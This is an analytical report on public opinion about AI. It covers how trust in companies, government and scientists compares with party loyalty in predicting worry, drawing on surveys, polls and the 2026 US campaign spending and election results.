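Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation. Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally.

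Aiming for safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, making a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Putting governments in charge instead of firms added 2.9 points, as did making the rules international. The effect of safety was similar for the workplace, policing and warfare, but varied widely between countries.

| Effect on a proposal's chance of winning (percentage points) | Safety, not innovation | Government, not technology firms | International, not national |
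|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Several of the smallest effects could be due to chance, including the effects of safety in China and India and of international rules in the United States.

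Left-wing and right-wing people made similar choices. The researchers had predicted that left-wing people would more strongly prefer government to firms, but they found only limited support for this. Trust had a clearer influence on who people wanted in charge. People with more confidence in their government leaned more toward government rules. People with more confidence in technology companies leaned less that way, although even they slightly preferred government. The researchers hadn't planned the trust comparisons, so those results are weaker evidence than the main ones. How strongly people put safety first depended on how risky they thought AI was, as the researchers had predicted.

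Responses also differed between an elite group of 1,632 people, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, and a comparison group of 6,446 people who had none of these. Safety raised a proposal's chances by 8.5 points less among the elite, while government authority raised them by 8.6 points more. This looks like the populist story, in which ordinary people want protection from AI but are less willing than the elite to rely on the government for it.

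However, the difference between the elite and everyone else may partly be a difference between countries. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample were in the high-income group, compared with about 13% of the American, British and German samples. An elite group drawn heavily from India and China would care less about safety, and its Chinese members would strongly favor government, even if the elite and everyone else agreed within each country. The published comparison pools the seven countries, with no reported adjustment for this.

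### Distrust of business

The link between worry about AI and distrust of companies is older than ChatGPT. In July 2021, more than a year before its release, Schepman and Rodway (2022) surveyed 300 British adults online for *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. They measured distrust of corporations with 13 statements, such as "Corporations are driven by greed". They also scored people's views of AI's benefits separately from their views of its dangers, so a person could be both enthusiastic and anxious about AI.

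People who distrusted corporations were more negative about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, but especially the dangers. Someone one standard deviation more distrustful than average was about 0.32 standard deviations more negative about the dangers and 0.16 less positive about the benefits. These figures account for age, sex, education, computer expertise and personality.

Schepman and Rodway also measured trust in people generally, which had a different effect. Respondents who thought most people were trustworthy saw more benefits in AI but weren't significantly less worried about it. That suggests worry about AI has less to do with distrust of people in general than with distrust of the organisations in charge. But the link looks stronger than it is because two of the eight statements about AI's dangers were that organisations use AI unethically and that AI is used to spy on people,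 and anyone who distrusts corporations is likely to agree with both. The sample was also small and fairly young, with an average age of 33, and the analysis did not include politics.

A much larger survey also points to business leaders. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed Pew telephone interviews with 32,330 people in 20 economies. The paper is recent, but the interviews date from December 2019 to March 2020. Respondents said how much they trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what was right for their country, and Rice and Wu averaged the answers on a four-point scale. The outcome was whether respondents thought AI had been mostly good or mostly bad for society.

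Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of saying AI was good for society by 1.66 overall and by 1.71 in the United States. In the analysis, 57% of US respondents thought AI was good for society. An extra point of trust, a large difference on a four-point scale, would raise that to about 69%. The effect was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 places. In each of the other three, India, South Korea and Taiwan, more than three-quarters of people thought AI was good.

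Trust in business leaders had the strongest association with opinion on AI, while trust in the military had none. Rice and Wu had no measure of ideology, so their results can't show whether trust has a stronger association with opinion on AI than ideology does.

### When AI would replace a distrusted institution

In Europe, trust in political institutions predicted worry about AI better than left-right position did. *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2019 survey of 6,643 people in ten European Union countries. The survey measured institutional trust with six statements, such as "I trust the parliament", and asked about the risks and usefulness of letting AI make decisions in society. The model included trust, left-right position, distance from the political centre, privacy concerns and several personal traits, so it compares trust with politics directly.

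In this survey, more trusting people saw slightly less risk in AI. The most trusting people rated its risk about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than the least trusting did, and its usefulness about one point higher. Distrust was tied more to doubt that AI would be useful than to fear of it. Concern about online privacy predicted perceived risk far better than trust did, with a difference of 1.7 points between the least and the most concerned people.

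People on the left and right saw about the same amount of risk. Right-wing people were slightly more concerned that AI could lead to manipulation, but the two ends of the political scale differed by only about 0.15 points, compared with about 0.5 points between the least and the most trusting people. People far from the centre, in either direction, saw slightly more risk (about 0.2 points at the very ends of the scale), even after accounting for institutional trust. This roughly fits the anti-establishment account, although people far from the centre are not necessarily hostile to elites.

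The news media are an exception to the general pattern. When Araujo and colleagues asked whether a journalist or an AI system would make more accurate decisions about writing and recommending news, people who distrusted the media were more open to AI than people who trusted them. The effect was again small, with the least and most trusting people about half a point apart on a seven-point scale. Right-wing respondents were also somewhat more willing to replace journalists with AI.

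The effect of distrust depends partly on what AI would replace. A person who thinks journalists are biased may see an algorithm as an improvement, and people who distrust judges, doctors or benefits officers might reason the same way. But people far from the political centre preferred humans for all four media tasks in the survey, including moderating social media. The researchers had expected them to welcome AI as a way around mainstream editors.

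### Conspiracy thinking

Uscinski and colleagues' measure of anti-establishment orientation gives the most weight to statements about conspiracies, so a link between conspiracy thinking and worry about AI would support their account. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, found something close to such a link among 298 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe in conspiracies, with five statements, such as that many important things happen that the public never hears about. Another 12 statements measured how positively or negatively people thought and felt about AI and expected to act toward it.

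People who scored one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality were, on average, 0.22 standard deviations more negative about AI, after accounting for age, gender and eight personality traits. Adding conspiracy mentality to the model raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained by 4 percentage points, to 14%.

This is some evidence that an anti-establishment outlook would make people like AI less. But people can dislike AI without fearing it. Someone who finds AI dull and has no plans to use it could also get a low score. Stein and colleagues also recorded their respondents' political orientation but left it out of the model, so we can't tell from the result whether suspicion has an effect separate from politics.

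Suspicion can also result from how people see AI. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) describes four studies, with 1,897 participants, of belief in conspiracy theories that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity or that AI itself will oppress it. The first was a survey of 300 people. In the next two, with 400 people each, the researchers varied how autonomous AI seemed and how much it and humans depended on each other. People believed the conspiracy theories more when AI seemed more autonomous and less interdependent with humans, in most cases because they saw a greater threat to society. The last study repeated one of the experiments with 400 Americans and 397 people in China and found the same effect.

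If these results hold outside experiments, more autonomous AI agents could spread suspicion among people who had little of it before. The correlation between conspiracy thinking and worry about AI would then grow, even though general distrust of institutions hadn't caused the worry.

The belief that AI will oppress humanity is quite close to the fear that people will lose control of AI, which many AI researchers take seriously and which involves no secret plot. Researchers who count the belief about oppression as a conspiracy belief will find a link between conspiracy belief and worry about AI partly because they have asked about the same thing twice.

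### Left and right in Britain

The best evidence for a division along political lines comes from Britain. In *Artificial intelligence*, a British Social Attitudes chapter published in July 2025, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. They subtracted concern from benefit to give each use a score between −3 and +3, then compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third.

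| Use of AI | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Detecting the risk of cancer | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
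| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Right-wing people were more positive than left-wing people about every use of AI except driverless cars, where the two groups were equal. This remained true after Sippy and colleagues accounted for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, though the associations were fairly weak. The two groups differed more over AI's dangers than its benefits. For example, 68% of left-wing and 59% of right-wing people were concerned about mental health chatbots, but 36% and 35% thought they were beneficial.

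The largest differences concern AI that a powerful organisation uses to judge people. Many Britons already have a left-wing or right-wing view of welfare and the police, but few seem to have one of cancer scans. A second political scale, from libertarian to authoritarian, had an even larger effect on views of facial recognition. Authoritarians scored it 0.9 points higher than libertarians did, though libertarians were more positive about driverless cars.

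These may be differences in trust rather than ideology. Left-wing people who object to facial recognition might do so because they distrust the police, and right-wing people with equally little trust might object just as much. Sippy and colleagues did not account for trust, so their results can't rule this out. The left and right may also want different things, such as equal treatment or strict enforcement of welfare rules, in which case they would disagree even if both fully trusted the police and the welfare office.

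Support for regulating AI was as high on the right as on the left, as Lundgren and Tallberg also found, but their results differ on worry. Right-leaning people were slightly more likely to see AI as a risk in the seven-country survey, but were less concerned about most uses of it in Britain. Earlier American research, summarised by Sippy and colleagues, tended to find that conservatives saw AI as risky but opposed regulating it. By 2026, American polls found Democrats more worried. The link between left-right position and worry about AI is weak, and its direction depends on the country, the year and the question. Apart from the news media results, people who distrust institutions have had a more negative view of AI wherever researchers have measured both.

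### Party against distrust

The institutions people distrust help predict their worries about AI. In surveys from 2021 and 2025, distrust of companies had the strongest links to a general sense that AI is risky or dangerous. Distrust of government had a weaker link, and much of it disappeared when researchers accounted for distrust of companies. People who readily believe in conspiracies tend to dislike AI more, and people who have little trust in others tend to see fewer benefits in it. These studies provide little evidence about specific fears, such as losing a job or losing control of AI, because most combined several harms into one score or asked only about AI in general.

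*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) tested how a kind of trust and party each relate to concern about AI in the United States. In May 2024, 1,330 adults rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 to 7, including fake audio and images in elections, scams, the loss of a satisfying job and robots becoming conscious. The average rating was 4.45. Party made almost no difference. Republicans scored 0.03 points higher than people in neither party and Democrats scored 0.01 lower, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

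Trust in science, as the researchers define it, made much more difference. They measured it by asking people whether science can overcome almost any problem or whether it replaces old problems with new ones. Each step toward the optimistic answer on a seven-point scale lowered concern by 0.17 points, so the two ends of the scale differ by about one point, roughly four times the difference between women and men.

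But this doesn't clearly show that distrust matters more than party. The question measures optimism about what science does, and someone can trust scientists while expecting their discoveries to cause trouble. The model also held constant whether people thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate and whether they thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. If Democrats and Republicans differ in their concern because they differ on those questions, the model would hide the effect of party, just as holding perceived risk constant hid an effect of trust in the seven-country study.

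In May 2024 the party gap was probably partway through its reversal, so we would expect a small difference. A wide gap had opened by 2026, so it would be wrong to assume that party still makes no difference.

None of these studies compares party with distrust of institutions as predictors of the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. Palm and colleagues come closest, but only one of their eight outcomes, conscious robots, resembles advanced AI, and they combined it with the other seven. Araujo and colleagues compared trust with left-right position, but they studied automated decisions in Europe in 2019. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people recently, including in the United States, but they asked about economic ideology, not party, and about AI in general as a risk or an opportunity.

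Distrust of technology companies could probably account for only part of the party gap in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, in which 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. If worry follows a bell curve, the average Democrat and the average Republican differ by a little over half a standard deviation. If trust is linked to worry as strongly as in the seven-country survey (−0.33), the parties would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart in their trust in technology companies to produce that gap. The largest possible difference between two groups of equal size is 2, which would require every Democrat to give one answer and every Republican another. With a more realistic difference of half a standard deviation, distrust would account for about 6 of the 21 points.

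This is a rough estimate. A single survey question measures trust imperfectly, which makes the link between trust and worry look weaker than it is. The link might also be stronger in the United States than elsewhere, although the American figure was close to the overall one in the Pew interviews that Rice and Wu analysed. Even if the true link were twice as strong, a realistic difference in trust would explain only a little over half of the gap. General distrust of technology companies helps explain who worries about AI, but probably not why Democrats came to worry so much more than Republicans in 2026. Explaining that would require an effect of party itself, or a more specific distrust of the administration and the companies working with it.

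## Which institutions does the public distrust on AI?

People who distrust those in charge of AI may be thinking of the companies that build it, the federal government, the political parties or scientists. In June 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked 1,514 adults how much confidence they had in 18 American institutions. The table shows net confidence, the percentage with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence minus the percentage with very little or none.

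| Institution | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −67 | −66 | 1 point |
| Food and Drug Administration | −9 | −5 | 4 points |
| Congress | −35 | −50 | 15 points |
| Companies developing AI | −36 | −56 | 20 points |
| Business leaders | −5 | −38 | 33 points |
| National news media | −58 | −2 | 56 points |
| Executive branch of the federal government | 5 | −60 | 65 points |
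| Colleges and universities | −20 | 47 | 67 points |

Among all adults, 10% had high confidence in AI companies and 57% had little or none. Only Facebook did worse. Republicans rated AI companies 31 points lower than they rated business leaders, so a general dislike of business doesn't fully explain their distrust of AI companies.

### Confidence in federal regulation

Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions on whether the federal government can regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026 with one from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

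| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 → 2026 | Republicans, 2024 → 2026 | All adults, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | 62% → 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | 59% → 59% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government on AI. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to distrust it. The gap between the parties swung by 29 points, while the national share who distrusted the government on AI rose by only 5.

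Some of this distrust doesn't depend on who is president. Even with their own party in the White House, 54% of Democrats (in 2024) and 61% of Republicans (in 2026) had little or no confidence in the government on AI. Some may have expected no serious rules, and others clumsy rules that would hold American companies back. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

The national figure has moved just as little in Fox News polls. Fox News (2026) found in January that 36% of registered voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly and 63% were not. The confident share was 39% in 2023, but each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, compares the same two figures and concludes that doubt is growing.

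The few groups with a confident majority in January were mostly on the right, including MAGA supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). MAGA supporters trust the federal government on AI more than most Americans do, even though their movement has long been hostile to federal agencies.

Republicans are less sure about Trump's AI policy than about his performance as president. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 57% of registered voters said that the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, or seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). A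 third of Republicans faulted the administration, according to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

### Why trust in government changes sides

Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) points to research showing that many Americans associate the federal government with elected officials. When pollsters mention "the government", these people think of the president and other politicians rather than the officials who inspect meat or run laboratories. Supporters of the president's party are then partly rating their own side, and their trust rises when their party wins.

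Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, brings together polls going back to 1958 on whether people trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Since the 1970s, trust has generally been higher in the president's party. These are some of Pew's figures over the past two decades, again including independents who lean toward a party:

| Pew poll | President | Democrats who trust the government | Republicans who trust the government |
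|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 20% | 53% |
| March 2010 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | 32% | 13% |
| October 2015 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | 26% | 11% |
| April 2017 | Donald Trump (Republican) | 15% | 28% |
| August 2020 | Donald Trump (Republican) | 12% | 28% |
| April 2021 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | 36% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | 35% | 11% |
| September 2025 | Donald Trump (Republican) | 9% | 26% |

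Republicans used to react more strongly than Democrats to a change of president. In the last two changes, the parties moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so the national average barely changed.

Trust in the government can change before the government itself does. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 37% of Democrats trusted the government in October 2024. That fell to 28% by early December, after Trump had won the election but while Biden was still president, and to 10% by early February 2025, about two weeks into Trump's term. Over the same months, Republicans' trust rose from 12% to 17% and then to 23%. Federal agencies can't have become much better or worse at their work that quickly.

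The effect has also grown. According to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025), the party gap in trust in the executive branch averaged 26 points in the 1970s and 80 points in this decade. Over that time, trust rose from 75% to 87% among the president's supporters but fell from 49% to 7% among the opposing party.

State governments don't have the same problem nationally, because each party governs some of the states. Gallup found that 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trusted their own state's government. But voters don't necessarily want states to take charge of AI. In May 2026, Balara reported that 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI rules, while 39% thought state governments should. An even larger share, 54%, said the tech industry should, perhaps because some took "responsibility" to mean a duty to behave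 well rather than the right to write the rules.

### Is distrust of companies steadier?

Democrats and Republicans differ less in their distrust of AI companies than in their distrust of the government, but a gap has opened on companies too. In the Pew surveys, distrust of companies was one point higher among Republicans in 2024 and 12 points higher among Democrats in 2026. That 13-point swing is a little under half the swing on government. Nationally, distrust of companies was 59% in both years, but it rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

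Some of this probably comes from the change of president. Deseret News (2025) reports that Democrats' confidence in technology companies fell sharply in that year's Gallup poll, after Trump returned to office. Their confidence in newspapers, which are not allies of his, also fell sharply. Democrats seem to have lost confidence in institutions in general, including technology companies.

The Marquette Law School Poll allows a rough estimate of how much this general mood matters. Net confidence in AI companies was 0 among people who trusted the federal government always or most of the time, −52 among those who trusted it only some of the time, and −74 among those who never did. The most trusting group included 28% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats, while 11% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats never trusted the government. If confidence in AI companies depended only on trust in government,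 these shares would put net confidence at about −40 among Republicans and −52 among Democrats. That gap would be 12 points, while the actual gap was 20.

The same calculation can be applied to the summer of 2024, when more Democrats than Republicans trusted the government. That difference alone would have made Republicans more distrustful of AI companies by about 10 points. Adding the 8 points of Democratic distrust that trust in government didn't explain in 2026 leaves the parties almost level, which is what Pew found in 2024. The match is this close partly by luck. The calculation also assumes that people with the same trust in government felt the same about AI companies in both years, and it counts some of the effect of party as an effect of trust, since most people who trusted the government in 2026 were Republicans. Still, the result suggests that Republicans would turn further against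 AI companies under a Democratic president.

Distrust of technology companies has also grown in the country as a whole, which would not happen if the parties had simply traded positions. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies in June 2026, down from 32% in 2020, when Gallup first asked, and the lowest figure so far. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in one year. In September, 73% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

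### Neither party has won voters' trust on AI

Many people reject both parties on AI when polls give them that option. In *Poll*, NBC News's report on its survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 20% thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Another 33% said neither was good at it, and 24% said the two were about the same. No other issue in the survey had such low figures for both parties. By late September, Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

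Some Democrats and Republicans also doubt their own party on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same AP-NORC poll, only about half of the supporters of each party said their own party was better on AI. Roughly three in ten of each said neither party was.

Many of these doubters still choose a party when asked which would handle AI better. Fox News found in April that 51% of voters thought Democrats would and 46% thought Republicans would, with 84% of Republicans choosing their own party. A New York Times/Siena poll in September had Republicans ahead by 42% to 40% (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Both results are close to a tie, but the second is unusual because Democrats led on every other issue in the poll. Although 67% of people in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's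 handling of AI, that disapproval has not turned into trust in Democrats.

A general election is closer to the Fox question than to the AP-NORC one, because in most races only the Democrat and the Republican have a serious chance. Someone who trusts neither party on AI will usually vote for one of them anyway, probably for other reasons, and may later adopt that party's position on AI.

### Scientists

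There is much less polling on whether Americans trust scientists to handle AI. Eom and colleagues found in October 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to see AI as risky but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Their summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

The closest recent measure with party figures is confidence in colleges and universities, where many scientists work. Democrats have far more of it than Republicans. The measure is an imperfect substitute, because people also judge universities on tuition fees and campus politics. Republicans' distrust of universities has not faded with their own party in power, and Gallup describes Democrats' greater confidence in higher education as typical. If Americans start to judge warnings about AI by what they think of the professors who give them, the resulting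 party gap should survive a change of president.

So far, distrust of science seems to affect hopes for AI more than fears of it. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much authority they gave science, based on their trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and belief that science benefits society. In the group that gave science the least authority, 53% put AI in the top two categories of risk, compared with 48% in the group that gave it the most. The groups differed much more on expected benefits, at 18% and 37% respectively. Some of that difference was inevitable, because people who think science benefits society are likely to think AI will too.

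Support for federal funding of AI research varied more with attitudes to science than with political party. It was 32% among people who gave science the least authority and 62% among those who gave it the most, while Democrats and Republicans were about 10 points apart.

### Telling distrust of Washington from party loyalty

Most Democrats and most Republicans distrust AI companies, so worry that comes from this distrust could unite people across party lines. But the distrust would explain little of the existing party gap in worry. In Pew's data, the parties differ by about 0.3 standard deviations in their confidence in companies. If trust and worry are as strongly linked as in the seven-country survey, that difference accounts for only about 4 points of the 21-point gap in Quinnipiac's March poll.

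If worry about AI comes from distrust of the federal government, polls from any single year would still show people divided by party. Under Trump, Democrats would be the more worried party. Only polls taken under a Democratic president would show whether distrust of the government is the cause. If it is, Republicans should become the more worried party. If worry has instead become part of Democrats' politics, Democrats should stay more worried.

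Independents provide a weaker test that doesn't require waiting for an election. Gallup found that their trust in government was closer to Republicans' in 2024 and to Democrats' in 2025, which in both years was the party out of power. Independents were also closer to Democrats on worry about AI in 2026. That fits distrust of whoever governs at least as well as it fits a turn to the left, although Republicans may simply have become unusually calm about AI.

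## Do campaigns and votes on AI cross party lines?

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a stage in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event for people who want humans to keep control of AI. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both attacked the technology industry's power, but they disagreed about China, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and AI technology.

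It would be hard to cut off China's access to chips and also get it to sign a treaty. China's leaders would have little reason to sign one with a country that was trying to cut off their chips, unless they hoped to regain access in return. And someone who thinks like Bannon would consider a pause reckless if China could use it to catch up.

The Future of Life Institute organised the event and is also behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles include protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. In October 2025, the institute had published a much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The signatories wanted a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. They included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster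 Glenn Beck, but also Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Statements like these attract a wide range of people partly because they leave out hard choices, such as who would enforce the ban and what to do about China.

Bills have attracted a much narrower group. At the Assembly, Sanders said that he and Greg Casar, who are both on the left, would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of superintelligence. Sanders and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a national halt to building data centers, which Bannon, who holds no office, supported. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, no other senator had joined Sanders by early September,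 and the 14 lawmakers behind the House version were all Democrats.

### Votes on state AI laws

The fight over *preemption*, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own rules on a subject, has divided Republicans more. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for the bill, and only two Republicans voted against it. The vote is weak evidence of a party split on AI, because the bill was mainly about taxes and health spending, and few members are likely to have based their vote on the AI clause.

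The Senate voted on the clause separately on 1 July 2025 and removed it by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voted to keep the clause.

The senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. Ted Cruz, who had championed the clause, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn fell apart. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected, but governors have reasons to protect state powers whether or not AI worries them. Still, the vote showed that supporters of preemption could not count on Republican senators. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, and gave up after members of both parties objected. Trump then turned to the executive order of December 2025.

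These votes fit broad concern about AI better than a split along party lines. But they were votes to block a proposal, and a senator who wants strict AI laws can vote the same way as one who only wants Texas to decide for itself.

### Who pays for the campaigns

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) divides the people trying to influence AI policy into six camps. Her guide comes from the Higher Ground Institute, an affiliate of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic and progressive campaigns, so it describes the camps from a Democratic perspective. Its spending figures come from federal campaign-finance records collected by Transformer, a news site about AI.

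Three of the camps spent money on the 2026 elections through super PACs, campaign groups that are allowed to raise and spend unlimited sums but not to coordinate with candidates.

| Camp | What it wants | Main campaign groups | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Fast development, and one federal law in place of state laws | Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) |
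| AI Safety | Binding rules for the most advanced developers, with both parties behind them | Public First | The AI company Anthropic ($40 million to the network's nonprofit), its chief executive and some of its researchers |
| AI Populists | Less power for the people who control AI, and a Democratic Party that stands up to them | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |

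The other three are the MAGA Populists, who share the left's hostility to big technology companies, and two camps that Gage calls AI Ethics and the Pragmatists. None of the three had a super PAC.

By 6 November, the Tech Right's super PACs had spent $27.9 million, and those of the other two camps had spent $44.4 million. The side that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's allies by about 60%. But Anthropic, a leading AI company, was a major source of that side's money, so a voter who distrusts all AI companies has some reason to be suspicious of both sides.

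The populists are the most partisan of the three camps in their spending, although we might expect them to work across party lines the most if AI politics were organised around distrust of elites. Leading the Future and Public First each have separate groups for backing Democrats and Republicans. The AI Populists want opposition to the industry to become a Democratic cause, and the MAGA Populists have no comparable fund. Sanders and Bannon can share a stage, but nobody has built a joint campaign fund for candidates like them.

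### Candidates in a Democratic wave

The Democrats that Public First backed won in November, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists for it, but won some safe seats and one Florida district. The industry-friendly Alliance for a Better Future spent money on three Republican Senate candidates, who all lost.

| Group | Position on AI rules | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
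|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | Lighter | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lighter | None | 0 of 3 won |

The five Democrats all won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. The one Republican winner was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the safety network, Public First, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, even though industry support was supposedly a liability that year.

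The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won a Senate race in South Carolina. In *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, Edwards-Levy (2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Finding out whether AI moved votes would require comparing each candidate with others from the same party in similar districts, not just counting wins and losses.

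A Democratic wave could also explain all but one of the defeats in the AI Populists' record. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but that counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, because both groups targeted him. Of the ten people who lost, nine were Republicans and one was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles.

Criticising AI did little to protect Republicans either. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development and stop new data centers in the state for a year, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Both he and Husted, who sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for their utilities, lost. Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million on Rogers despite his call for a slowdown, which suggests that even pro-industry donors sometimes cared more about party than about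 AI.

What voters say influenced them depends heavily on how the question is asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 89% for the cost of living and 90% for government corruption. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment by the pollster TrueDot.ai, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election and randomly split them into two groups. TrueDot asked one group how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only then how much. In that group, 33% said that data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey, but that can't easily explain a difference between two randomly assigned groups.

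Only 3% of TrueDot's respondents called data centers the most important issue in their vote.

Most voters who opposed a data center in their community chose Democrats, according to the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This would have happened even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because more Democrats than Republicans already oppose data centers. Most Republicans in the poll also opposed one in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

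One poll suggests that voters have begun to link data centers to a party. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, in a poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power. In NBC's poll that spring, the parties were almost tied on AI and most people preferred neither. The two polls asked different people about different subjects, and Climate Power has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign on data centers. Still, some shift toward Democrats on the issue would not be surprising after an election in which their candidates attacked data centers so often.

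### Primaries

A swing toward one party can't explain who wins a primary, because all the candidates in a race belong to the same party. If distrust were driving votes, outsiders who attacked data centers should have done well in both parties' primaries. Results from several states mostly don't support that idea.

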